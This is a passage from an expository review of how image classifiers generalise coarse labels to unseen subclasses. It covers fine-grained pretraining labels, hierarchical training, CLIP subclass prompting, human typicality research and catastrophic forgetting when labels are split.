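Whether a classifier learned about a subclass during pretraining matters little in practice if the subclass is old and well photographed. Starting from a pretrained model is the standard way to build a classifier, and users of an app that recognises Dalmatians won't care when it learned to do so. But pretraining data can't include subclasses that didn't exist when it was collected, such as COVID-19 pneumonia in 2018, and it may include few examples of those that are rare on the web. A hospital that relied on a small gap measured on familiar diseases could badly overestimate how well its system would handle a new one.

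### A test that would separate the two

Researchers could separate prior exposure from better extension by pretraining the same network twice. One copy would learn from the full collection. The other would learn from a collection without the test subclasses, topped up with other images to the same size. The researchers would adapt both copies with the same labelled images and compare their gaps with that of a network trained from scratch. If $G_0$ is the gap without pretraining, $G_-$ the gap when pretraining excludes the test subclasses, and $G_+$ the gap when it includes them, then

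$$G_0 - G_+ = (G_0 - G_-) + (G_- - G_+).$$

The first bracket is how much better the model extends the label, and the second is the effect of prior exposure. If the three gaps were 34, 27 and 14 points, prior exposure would account for 13 points of the 20-point reduction.

Researchers could do this fairly easily on Living-17. Its unseen subclasses are only 34 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they could drop those classes, repeat the MoCo-v2 pretraining on the rest and rerun Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Removing close relatives as well would show how far the label extends when the pretraining data contain nothing similar. For an image-text model, researchers could train another copy on data that keep the pictures of gorillas but leave out any caption describing them as apes, which would separate exposure to the animal from exposure to the label.

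Retraining the largest models would cost too much for most researchers. They could instead test subclasses that appeared after a model's pretraining data were collected, such as new car designs, and compare that model with a newer one whose data include them. The newer model may be better at everything, so they would also need to test both models on older cars. If the newer model gained 10 points on the new designs and 2 on the old ones, about 8 points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of exposure to the new designs.

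## Does training with finer labels help coarse classification?

A developer can also keep the same photographs and change their labels. For example, a classifier meant to tell dogs from cats could be trained on "poodle", "terrier", "Persian" and "Siamese", with any predicted dog breed then counted as "dog". The network would have to keep differences between breeds that it could otherwise discard, so finer labels should help if missing features cause its failures. In experiments, finer labels help slightly on subclasses that are in the training data, if each label has enough images. The few direct tests on unseen subclasses found little or no gain.

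### Common features and rare ones

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, assume that a dog has some features that most dogs share, such as the shape of the ears, and others peculiar to its breed. A network trained on "dog" and "cat" can reach a low training loss using the shared features alone. It then fails on hard images where those features are missing, such as a close-up of fur. Breed labels make the network learn the rarer features too, and these can identify the dog when its ears are not visible.

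They prove a version of this for a simplified kind of image, and set out the model more fully in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024). An image is a collection of patches, and each patch $x_p$ is a list of $d$ numbers. A dog of breed $c$ has three kinds of patch:

$$x_p = \alpha_p v_{\text{dog}} + \zeta_p, \qquad x_p = \alpha_p v_c + \zeta_p, \qquad x_p = \zeta_p.$$

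Here $v_{\text{dog}}$ is the feature all dogs share, $v_c$ is the breed's own feature, $\alpha_p$ is close to 1 and $\zeta_p$ is random noise. An easy image has about equal numbers of patches with the shared feature and patches with the breed's feature. A hard image has noise in place of the shared feature, as well as distractions, including faint traces of the feature all cats share.

The network has one layer of feature detectors, and training strengthens each detector in proportion to how often its feature occurs. Suppose "dog" covers $k$ equally common breeds. The shared feature is in every training image of a dog, but each breed's feature is in only one in $k$. With coarse labels, the shared feature's detectors therefore grow about $k$ times as fast as each breed's detectors. Once they are strong enough to make the penalty almost zero, training does little to strengthen the others. With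 breed labels, every image labelled "poodle" contains both the shared feature and the poodle feature, so both kinds of detector grow about equally fast.

Suppose there are 100 dog breeds, and a network trained on coarse labels ends up with a response of 5 to the feature they all share. Its response to the feature specific to each breed is then about 0.05. If a photograph of a dog hides the shared feature and contains a distraction that adds 0.2 to the score for "cat", the network labels it "cat". A network trained on breed labels would respond far more strongly to the breed's feature and label the photograph "dog".

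The theorem says that after coarse training,

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{easy}) \le o(1), \qquad P(\text{error} \mid \text{hard}) \ge \Omega(1),$$

while after training on breeds both probabilities are at most $o(1)$. The symbol $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $d$ grows, and $\Omega(1)$ for one that stays above some fixed positive number. So coarse training keeps failing on a share of the hard images, however long it runs within a very generous limit.

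The proof makes the strong assumptions that all features are equally strong and at right angles to one another, that the labels contain no errors, and that the network trains only on easy images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption exaggerates the effect. The number of breeds must also exceed a high power of $\log d$ but stay below $d^{0.4}$. If the hidden constants are all 1, no $d$ below about $10^{120}$ satisfies both conditions. The proof is therefore better evidence for a mechanism than for the size of the effect in real networks.

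### Up to 21,843 labels

Hong and colleagues pretrained a ViT-B/16 on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 12.7 million training images. One run used its 21,843 narrowest labels, and the others replaced each label with a broader one from higher in the WordNet hierarchy. They then adapted each network to two tasks: classifying images into ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, and deciding whether an image shows a living thing. The table gives accuracies in percent.

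| Labels in pretraining | 1,000 classes, whole network fine-tuned | 1,000 classes, last layer only | Living thing or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 92.5 |
| 160 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 92.7 |
| 519 | 77.5 | 69.0 | 93.0 |
| 2,281 | 80.3 | 75.7 | 93.3 |
| 5,995 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 93.2 |
| 21,843 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 93.4 |
| None but the task's own | 77.9 | – | 92.1 |

The large gains in the middle columns are weak evidence about coarse classification, because the task in those columns is fine classification. A network pretrained on 38 labels has learned to treat many of the 1,000 classes alike and must then learn to separate them.

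The last column directly tests coarse classification. Going from two labels to 21,843 raised accuracy by 1.3 points, which removed about 17% of the errors, and 519 labels gave most of that gain. Each pretraining run used a single random seed, so the small differences between neighbouring rows could be noise.

The gain also depended on fine-tuning the whole network. When only the last layer was refitted, the network pretrained on the narrowest labels scored 87.5% on the living-thing task, compared with 91.7% for the one pretrained on the two coarse labels. Finer labels evidently gave the network a better starting point for learning the coarse task, but its features weren't better for that task until they were fine-tuned.

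### When finer labels stop helping

Hong and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, in which networks sorted 500,000 wildlife photographs from iNaturalist into 11 broad groups. They pretrained every network on the same photographs and then fine-tuned it on the 11 labels, so only the pretraining labels differed. The table shows the lowest error that a ResNet-34 reached with each kind of pretraining label.

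| Pretraining labels | Number of labels at the lowest error | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 broad groups | 11 | 5.25 |
| Biological classification | 1,103 | 4.79 |
| Clusters within each broad group | 22 | 5.14 |
| Clusters across all photographs | 44 | 5.42 |
| Random labels | 1,408 | 6.10 |

Training with the biological labels cut the error by 0.46 points. Using clusters of photographs with similar CLIP features as labels reduced the error slightly when each cluster stayed within one broad group, but increased it when clusters could mix groups. A developer therefore can't get the full benefit by generating the finer labels through clustering.

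The network in the first row trained on the 11 labels twice, to match the two stages that the others went through. After one round its error was 5.87%, and the second round alone reduced it by 0.62 points, more than the biological labels did. Comparing two-stage training on fine labels with one round on coarse labels would therefore have more than doubled the apparent benefit.

Hong and colleagues describe the error as U-shaped, because it falls as the biological labels get finer and then rises again. The rise is slight. With 6,485 labels, or about 77 photographs each, the ResNet-34's error rose to 4.84%, an increase within the variation between runs. A ResNet-50's error rose more clearly, from 4.20% to 4.33%. On the standard ImageNet, splitting the 1,000 classes into clusters brought no gain, which Hong and colleagues attribute to a shortage of images, since each class has only about a thousand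 to divide.

Finer labels can also make training harder. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* compared fine and coarse labels for training small networks to separate two coarse classes. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, a network with ten hidden neurons did better with fine labels when it had few training images, and better with coarse labels when it had many. Accuracy on the training images also fell at the point where fine labels became the worse choice, so the network was starting to have trouble learning distinctions that the coarse task didn't need. In general, fine labels helped most when the network had many adjustable weights for each training image.

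The benefit of fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. When the coarse task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, fine labels never helped a network with 30 hidden neurons. The boundary between cats and dogs is irrelevant to that task, which the paper calls "boundary redundancy". Fine labels consistently helped when the coarse classes mixed unlike things, so that almost every boundary between fine classes was also a boundary between coarse ones. This suggests that fine labels may help less with a class such as "dog", whose subclasses belong together naturally. But these networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues found gains with natural groupings in much larger ones.

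### From hard images to unseen subclasses

All the experiments above test subclasses that were in the training data. Hong and colleagues assume that the training images and the images the model later classifies are of the same kinds, and they leave other cases to future work. They don't claim that finer labels also help with unseen subclasses, which one might infer because a hard image of a poodle and an ordinary image of an unseen breed may both lack the usual signs of a dog.

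Their model doesn't support the inference either. Suppose a new breed has its own feature $v_{\text{new}}$, at right angles to all the others. No training image contains this feature, so training doesn't strengthen its detectors, whichever labels the developer uses. If a photograph of the new breed also shows the feature all dogs share, the coarse network already classifies it correctly. Otherwise, breed labels could help only if the new breed shared a rare feature with a trained one, as a Dalmatian might share its spots with a spotted hound. Real breeds do overlap like this, but the model excludes such overlap.

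Su and colleagues measured the effect of finer labels directly by training networks on subclass names before fitting the coarse labels, and they call the result neutral. This is limited evidence against finer labels, because their tests had only two or three trained subclasses per label. In the theory, coarse training weakens a subclass's features by a factor of about $k$, the number of trained subclasses per label, so finer labels have little to restore when $k = 2$. Su and colleagues also froze the features after training on subclass names, which put the finer labels at a disadvantage in the living-thing test, even on familiar kinds of image.

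Their pretrained network had learned the names of all 383 trained subclasses in ImageNet-25, so it comes closer to a test with many subclasses. Its accuracy gap was hardly smaller, but it had also trained on more images, and its features were again frozen. A better experiment would train a network on the 383 names using only ImageNet-25's images, fine-tune the whole network on the 25 coarse labels, and test it on the 3,872 unseen subclasses. Until someone does this, any benefit of finer labels on unseen subclasses is mostly inferred from results on known ones.

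### Adding broader labels instead

Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, tested on unseen subclasses, but the labels they added were broader than the target label. They trained their network to label a frog as both a frog and an amphibian, without labels for the kinds of frog. They hoped that learning the broad groups would make the network depend less on the particular subclasses in its training set.

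They gave a ResNet-18 a separate output for each level of the hierarchy, with the broadest first. An image counts towards the penalty at one level only if the network has classified it correctly at every level above:

$$L_l = V_{1\to l}\;\ell\bigl(F_l(x), y_l\bigr),$$

where $F_l(x)$ is the output at level $l$, $y_l$ is the label there, and $V_{1\to l}$ is 1 if all the earlier answers were right and 0 otherwise. A frog that the network takes for a mammal therefore doesn't train the "frog" output until the network has corrected the larger mistake.

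They tested this on three of the BREEDS benchmarks (Living-17, Non-living-26 and Entity-30) and on two small datasets of their own that share the same ten labels. The subclasses used for training in one small dataset were the unseen subclasses in the other. The table covers Living-17, Non-living-26 and both small datasets. Each cell gives accuracy on trained subclasses, then on unseen ones, with the gap in brackets.

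| Test | Ordinary training | Training with the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Own dataset 1 | 84.8 → 49.5 (35.3) | 88.1 → 53.9 (34.2) |
| Own dataset 2 | 77.7 → 55.5 (22.2) | 82.3 → 59.3 (23.0) |
| Living-17 | 92.3 → 57.0 (35.3) | 93.2 → 60.5 (32.6) |
| Non-living-26 | 88.3 → 42.1 (46.2) | 87.4 → 42.9 (44.5) |

In these four tests, accuracy on unseen subclasses rose by 0.9 to 4.4 points. On the two small datasets, accuracy on trained subclasses rose about as much, so the network improved overall without extending its labels much further. The gap between the two accuracies narrowed most on Living-17, by 2.6 points. Swapping the trained and unseen subclasses changed the gap far more, from 35.3 to 22.2 points under ordinary training. The gap can therefore differ widely between splits, even when the labels are the same.

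Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the severity of mistakes by counting the steps in the hierarchy between the network's answer and the right one. Calling a cat a dog is two steps, and calling it a salamander is four. On unseen subclasses in Living-17, training with the hierarchy lowered the average distance by about 11%. Most of that drop came from the network making 8% fewer mistakes, since a correct answer counts as zero steps. The remaining mistakes were only about 3% milder. On their second dataset, the average distance fell by no larger a percentage than the number of mistakes, so the remaining mistakes were no milder on average.

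### Naming the subclasses at the time of use

A developer can give an image-text model such as CLIP finer labels without any training. CLIP normally compares a photograph's features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and assigns the label of the closest caption. *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) replaces each coarse label with a list of its subclasses. CLIP finds the best match among all the subclasses, and the program returns that subclass's coarse label.

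To guard against poor subclass lists, they multiply each subclass's probability by the probability CLIP gives to its coarse label. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a husky 0.40 for "husky" and 0.45 for "grey wolf". When it compares the coarse labels, it gives 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "wolf". The products are 0.28 for "husky" and 0.135 for "grey wolf", so the answer is "dog".

Novack and colleagues tried each dataset's true list of subclasses, and a list of ten subclasses per label from the language model GPT-3. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its 20 coarse labels, and the ObjectNet test groups the dataset's objects under 11 labels. The BREEDS figures are averages over ordinary photographs and altered versions such as sketches, so they aren't comparable with those in earlier tables.

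| Dataset | Coarse names only (%) | True subclasses (%) | GPT-3's subclasses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 79.8 | 90.7 | 81.7 |
| Entity-13 | 77.5 | 92.6 | 78.1 |
| Entity-30 | 70.3 | 88.9 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-20 | 59.6 | 85.3 | 65.0 |
| ObjectNet | 53.1 | 85.3 | 53.5 |

Using the true lists of subclass names raised accuracy by 18.6 points on Entity-30 without changing any of CLIP's weights. CLIP's features must already have contained the information needed, and classifying by the coarse name alone used them poorly. The gain was smallest on Living-17, whose labels are ordinary words such as "parrot", and large on CIFAR-20, where one label is "large man-made outdoor things". The lists didn't have to be exact, since accuracy in the BREEDS tests fell by only 0.6 to 2.2 points when Novack and colleagues added every other ImageNet subclass of each label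 to the lists.

However, the true subclass lists also show how the dataset's makers defined their categories. In the ObjectNet test, the only subclass of "beverage" is a drinking cup, and "wheeled vehicle" consists of baskets and bicycles. Nobody could work that out from the coarse names, so some of the 32-point gain comes from giving CLIP this dataset's definitions of the labels.

These results show what happens when a list of subclasses omits some of the true ones. When asked for types of "equipment", GPT-3 listed trowels, hoes and rakes, but the photographs showed laptops, printers and mobile phones. It guessed none of the true subclasses for that label, and the gain across all of ObjectNet shrank to 0.4 points. Lists of 50 subclasses per label raised the ObjectNet gain to 4.9 points, but longer lists brought no consistent improvement on the other datasets. CLIP's training data probably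 included nearly all of the true subclasses, so these results don't measure how it handles subclasses it wasn't trained on.

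## Typical and atypical members of a category, in people and in networks

People also handle some subclasses better than others. Most people know that penguins are birds but consider robins better examples. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1970s. Their results help show which failures on new subclasses are specific to networks and which also occur when people rely on similarity.

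### Some members are better examples than others

Typicality is how good an example of its category something is. To measure it, Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category's name. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated six items from each of eight categories. The ratings were reliable and predicted how quickly people could judge sentences of the form "A (member) is a (category)". People tend to confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "a penguin is a bird", though they accept both.

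Familiarity only partly explains typicality. A textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*, points out that we may see rugs and tables equally often, yet a table is a much more typical piece of furniture. Hampton (1997), in *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions*, found that how fast people categorise an item depends on how readily they associate it with the category and how similar it is to the category's other members. When the task was easy, showing people the items beforehand changed only the effect of association.

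Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that typical members are those that share the most attributes with the rest of the category. They took 20 items from each of six categories, such as furniture and vehicles, and had 20 students list the attributes of each item. Each item's score was

$$F_i = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a,$$

where $A_i$ is the set of attributes of item $i$, and $n_a$ is the number of items in the category that have attribute $a$. An item whose three attributes belong to 18, 15 and 10 of the items scores 43, while one whose attributes belong to 18, 2 and 1 scores 21. The rank correlation between these scores and typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Typical items were also less likely to belong to other categories.

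Four of the six categories had only one attribute that all 20 items shared, and the other two had none. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, but the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had only two. A network that learned "vehicle" from the first five could rely on dozens of cues that the other five don't all share.

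These correlations don't show that shared attributes cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings, where they could control what the members shared. When a string shared more letters with the others in its category, people learned it more easily, identified it faster and rated it as a better example.

Such results led to prototype theory, which holds that people represent a category by its best examples or central features and judge other things by their similarity to these. On the older view, a category has a definition, and everything that meets it is equally a member. Prototype theory explains why some cases are unclear. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but on intermediate items such as bookends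 they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. A benchmark that marks one answer as correct for such items would score networks on questions that people disagree about.

### Extending a property to other members

Typicality also affects what people infer about a category. In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues studied arguments such as "Robins have sesamoid bones, therefore ostriches have sesamoid bones". Most people know nothing about sesamoid bones, so they have to judge the argument by how robins and ostriches are related.

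Their similarity-coverage model predicts how strong an argument seems from two quantities. One is the similarity between the animals in the premises and the animal in the conclusion. The other is coverage, which is how well the premises represent the narrowest category that includes all the animals mentioned. If $P$ is the set of premise animals, $C$ the conclusion animal and $K$ that category, then

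$$\text{strength} = \alpha \max_{p \in P} \mathrm{sim}(p, C) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \max_{p \in P} \mathrm{sim}(p, k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two. If the conclusion is about the whole category, the strength is simply the coverage.

Suppose there are only five kinds of bird, with these similarities:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Duck | Penguin | Ostrich |
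|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a robin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Similarity to a penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Robins have a coverage of 0.54, the average of the first row. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.72, and the argument to ostriches has a strength of 0.32. The argument from robins to all birds has a strength of 0.54, so the model predicts that people will find it stronger than the argument to ostriches. Osherson and colleagues found that they do, even though anything true of all birds must be true of ostriches.

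The model also predicts that people find varied evidence more convincing. If both robins and penguins have the property, the model scores each bird by its similarity to whichever of the two it resembles more, and coverage rises to 0.80. Adding sparrows to robins instead would raise coverage only slightly, because sparrows resemble the same birds that robins do. This is similar to the coverage explanation of why networks fail on new subclasses, but similarity is easier to measure in the psychological model, because researchers can ask people how alike two birds are.

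Protopapas (2015) simulated ten findings from Osherson and colleagues' work, including the effect of varied premises, using a small network based on an earlier model of how people learn facts about things. The simulations supported most of the predictions.

### Uncomfortable handmade sofas

Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, tested whether people extend a familiar property of a category to an unusual subclass. They wrote 28 pairs of sentences such as "All sofas have backrests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". Anyone who accepts the first should accept the second, because uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of sentence.

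| How students saw the sentences | General sentence accepted (%) | Narrower sentence accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only one sentence from each pair | 72 | 51 |
| Both sentences, about 18 sentences apart | 76 | 63 |
| Only one from each pair, with "all" sometimes replaced by a stronger phrase | 72 | 60 |
| Both sentences, side by side | 72 | 64 |

When students judged both sentences some distance apart, they accepted the general one but rejected the narrower one 27% of the time, in either order. Even when they accepted both, they were usually more confident about the general sentence.

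Jönsson and Hampton checked several explanations that would make the students' answers reasonable. A separate group agreed 90% of the time that the narrower class belonged to the general one, so doubt about membership is an unlikely explanation. Phrases such as "every single" and "100%" didn't reliably reduce the effect, which suggests that students weren't reading "all" as "nearly all". The effect was also no larger for things whose existence was more doubtful, such as jungle ravens, so students don't seem to have rejected the narrower sentences because they doubted that such things existed.

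Jönsson and Hampton prefer the explanation that people judge these sentences by how strongly they associate the property with the concept, without thinking about which things belong to which class. People strongly associate backrests with sofas but not with uncomfortable handmade things, so combining the two ideas weakens the association. In this respect people behave rather like a network's last layer, which adds up weighted features and has no separate rule that whatever holds for all sofas holds for handmade ones.

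All the narrower sentences used unusual descriptions, so these experiments can't show whether an ordinary description would have had a smaller effect. Jönsson and Hampton cite an earlier study by Connolly, Fodor and colleagues in which ordinary descriptions did have a smaller effect, but its sentences didn't include "all". A sentence like "Sofas have backrests" allows exceptions, so people could accept it and doubt the narrower sentence without contradicting themselves.

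### When is doubt about a subclass an error?

It is often sensible to be less confident about an unusual subclass. If all we know is that robins have a certain bone, sparrows are a safer bet than ostriches. The error is to be less confident about ostriches than about all birds. Any ostrich without the bone is also a bird without it, so

$$P(\text{all birds have it}) \le P(\text{all ostriches have it}).$$

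Someone who breaks this rule could correct either the judgement about the whole category or the one about the subclass. Several of the general sentences in the sofa experiments were doubtful, including "All lambs are friendly" and "All saxophones are made of brass". A student who accepted "All ravens are black" but doubted it for young jungle ravens may have had good reason for the doubt, in which case the mistake was accepting the general sentence.

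Jönsson and Hampton considered a similar explanation, that the unusual description makes people think of exceptions they would otherwise overlook. But if so, seeing the narrower sentence first should have made students more cautious about the general one, and it didn't. When other students saw both sentences together and had to say which was more likely true, they chose the general one 46% of the time and the narrower one 4%, even though any exception to the narrower sentence is also an exception to the general one. Thinking of exceptions may explain some of the answers, but probably not most of them.

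A rule someone made, such as the café's "no dogs" rule, needs different treatment from a statement of fact. A person who hesitates to apply the rule to a guide dog doubts that the owner meant "all dogs", so it makes sense to ask the owner.

### Do image networks agree with people about typicality?

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, compared human typicality ratings with the outputs of three networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes. They used 16 new photographs from each of eight classes. Thirty people rated how well each photograph fitted their idea of the category, and each network's rating was the probability it gave to the correct class. They also tested an older kind of classifier based on simple visual features called SIFT. The table gives the rank correlations with the human ratings.

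| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | SIFT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
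| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The average ratings from two random halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.92, which is roughly the best score a network could get. The networks averaged 0.67, which is impressive given that nobody had trained them to predict typicality. The figures for single categories are much less certain. With 16 photographs, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

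Lake and colleagues averaged the features of each class's training images at every layer of the networks, then measured how far each new photograph was from that average. The correlation with human typicality ratings grew steadily stronger in later layers, so the networks had to compute fairly complex features before the photographs closest to the average mug tended to be the ones people rated most typical.

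Greater accuracy didn't clearly bring networks closer to people's typicality ratings. GoogLeNet made far fewer classification errors than AlexNet, but its correlation with those ratings was slightly lower when Lake and colleagues used probabilities, and slightly higher (0.69 against 0.67) when they used the scores before softmax. Similarly, *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) reports that more accurate vision models were no better at predicting which things people see as alike.

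People rated bed pillows as better examples of "pillow" than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat did the reverse. Lake and colleagues suggest that this was because ImageNet had surprisingly few bed pillows, which is a coverage problem. People also seemed to compare bananas with a spotless yellow ideal, but OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as the perfect ones. Most real bananas have some flaws, so a network trained only on photographs is unlikely to learn that ideal.

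The experiment tested narrow classes that the networks had trained on, so the results may not extend to coarse labels. Lake and colleagues mention laboratory studies in which learning to tell two categories apart discouraged people from forming prototypes. They suggest that with 1,000 classes, learning 1,000 prototypes may be easier for a network than learning 499,500 rules, one for each pair of classes. The networks in the BREEDS tests had only 13 to 30 labels, so learning prototypes may have been less of an advantage for them.

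A rank correlation also does not measure how much a network's confidence falls for less typical members. A network that gives a golden retriever a 0.95 probability of being a dog and a hairless Chihuahua 0.85 ranks them as people do, but it could still be far too confident about the Chihuahua, as Su and colleagues' networks were about unseen subclasses.

### Language models

Language models learn mostly from text, which describes some members of a category far more often than others. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) gave language models tests adapted from experiments in which typicality affects how people process sentences. It concluded that models of that time had difficulty acquiring human-like knowledge of categories from text alone.

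*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found clearer signs of typicality. The models' probabilities correlated positively and significantly with human typicality ratings in nearly all the categories tested. The correlation was much higher in masked models, which fill in a missing word from the text on both sides, than in causal models, which predict each word from the text before it.

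The two kinds of model differed more sharply in their uncertainty. Masked models tended to become less certain as items became less typical, as people do, but causal models showed the opposite pattern. Chatbots generally use causal models, so if they behave the same way, a developer couldn't rely on uncertainty to flag unusual cases. It is very uncertain whether they do, because chatbots are now much bigger than the models of 2023 and have had far more training.

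These also test whether a model links an item to its category, and a model could do that well without applying what it has learned about the category to the item. To test this second ability, a researcher could tell the model that an invented animal is a bird, vary how closely the description resembles a robin, and ask whether the animal lays eggs.

### Where people have another way to answer

People and networks both generalize less readily to things unlike the examples they know. But people can often classify an atypical thing correctly because someone has told them what it is. A child who has learned that penguins are birds doesn't have to work it out from a penguin's shape. An image classifier has only the photograph, so an unusual appearance can change the label it assigns.

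People can also set similarity aside when they notice that one class includes another. When students judged the general and narrower sentences side by side, 12% of their answers were inconsistent in the way Jönsson and Hampton predicted, compared with 20% when the sentences were far apart. Leaving out six pairs in which the class relation was less clear reduced the 12% to 9%, and the effect was no longer significant on their stricter test. Jönsson and Hampton also cite work by Steven Sloman in which similar errors disappeared when the argument stated the class relation outright.

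There is less evidence here that people reason from causes. Jönsson and Hampton suggest that someone who knows that animals' colours often serve as camouflage might doubt whether jungle ravens are black, but they didn't test whether anyone reasoned that way. People can reason from causes, though. For example, a doctor who learns that a virus causes a new kind of pneumonia can infer that antibiotics won't cure it, even if the X-ray looks just like bacterial pneumonia.

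The contrast is weaker for models that take text as well as images, since a user can give them a definition, much as Novack and colleagues gave CLIP lists of subclasses. We also lack a fair comparison of people and networks on new subclasses, because the subclasses in the BREEDS study were new to the networks but not to the crowdworkers. Invented categories like Rosch and Mervis's letter strings would be fairer, because people and networks could learn them from the same examples.

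## Splitting a label after deployment

Suppose the owner of the photo app wants it to name breeds. The old training photos are labeled only "dog", while the new ones are labeled "poodle" or "terrier". The network's features may already separate some of the breeds, which makes the new labels easier to learn. But training on them can make the network lose the old label, whereas a child who learns the word "poodle" still calls poodles dogs.

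### How a network forgets "dog"

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Training lowers the penalty only on the data it uses, so the weights can move to values that work badly on earlier data.

Splitting a label makes this worse, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of one label lowers that of the others. Suppose the network gives a photo of a poodle a score of 4 for "dog" and 0 for the new label "poodle". The probability of "poodle" is then 0.02, and the penalty is 4.02. Training raises the "poodle" score and lowers the "dog" score. If the two scores end up swapped, the penalty and the probability of "dog" both drop to 0.02. The last layer uses the same "dog" weights for every photo, so the network may also stop labeling terriers "dog".

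Both labels are true of the poodle, so the network should be able to output both. Mixing old photos into the new training data only partly solves this. If half the poodle photos are labeled "dog" and half "poodle", the network gets the lowest average penalty by giving each label a probability of 0.5. A developer can instead give every label its own yes-or-no output, so that both answers can be "yes". But a photo labeled only "poodle" then counts as a "no" for "dog", unless the missing label is filled in.

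### Keeping both labels

In *IIRC* (incremental implicitly-refined classification), Abdelsalam, Faramarzi and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks can learn the new label and still apply the old one. They grouped 77 of the CIFAR-100 classes under 15 coarse labels and left the other 23 without a coarse label. Training starts with ten coarse labels, then adds five labels in each of 21 further batches. A coarse label always comes before its subclasses, so the network learns "aquatic mammal" before "whale". Each training photo carries only its label from the current batch, but at test time the network has to give each photo every label that applies.

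If $Y$ is the set of correct labels and $\hat{Y}$ the set the network gives, the score for a photo is

$$\frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y \cup \hat{Y}|} \times \frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|\hat{Y}|}.$$

For a whale, answering only "whale" scores 0.5. Answering "aquatic mammal", "whale" and "seal" scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, so one wrong extra label lowers the score slightly more than one missing label does. The table gives average scores at the start and end of training.

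| Training method | After the first batch | After the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Replay 20 old photos per label | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| iCaRL-norm: replay, and also imitate the previous network's outputs | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| LUCIR: replay, and also keep the features close to their old values | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Replay every old photo with its original label | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Replay every old photo with all its labels filled in | 0.71 | 0.63 |

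The last two methods train on the same photos, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.63 comes from the labels. Storing more data therefore solves only part of the problem.

The errors also differed between methods. With simple replay, the network gave almost every photo one of the newest labels. LUCIR kept the coarse labels but failed to learn new ones. iCaRL-norm linked new labels to old ones well, and after ten further batches it called every whale an aquatic mammal. But it also applied "whale" to 48% of aquatic mammals when only 20% were whales, so it must have given that label to at least 35% of the seals, otters and other aquatic mammals. A system that took some action on anything labeled "whale" would have taken it on many of these animals too.

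### One photo per subclass

*Coarse-To-Fine Incremental Few-Shot Learning* (Xiang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) studies the harder case in which developers may have very few photos for each new label. On Living-17, the network first learns the 17 coarse labels. It then learns the 68 subclasses in seven rounds of up to ten subclasses, with one labelled photo per subclass and without reusing earlier photos. Each test photo has one correct answer, which may be a coarse label or a subclass.

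They noticed that the last layer's weights grew larger with each round, which gave the newest labels an advantage. Suppose a photo's features match the weights for "ape" with a similarity of 0.9 and those for a new label with a similarity of 0.4. If the new weights are three times as long, the scores are 0.9 and 1.2, and the new label wins. Their method, Knowe, scales all the weights to the same length, so the scores go back to 0.9 and 0.4. It also freezes the features and the weights for every label already learned. The features come from training on coarse labels combined with a loss that trains the model to tell individual photos apart.

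The table shows the effect of removing each part. The averages cover only the seven rounds after the split because every version scored 93% to 95% before it.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy after the last round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowe | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| Features not frozen | 44.4 | 43.5 |
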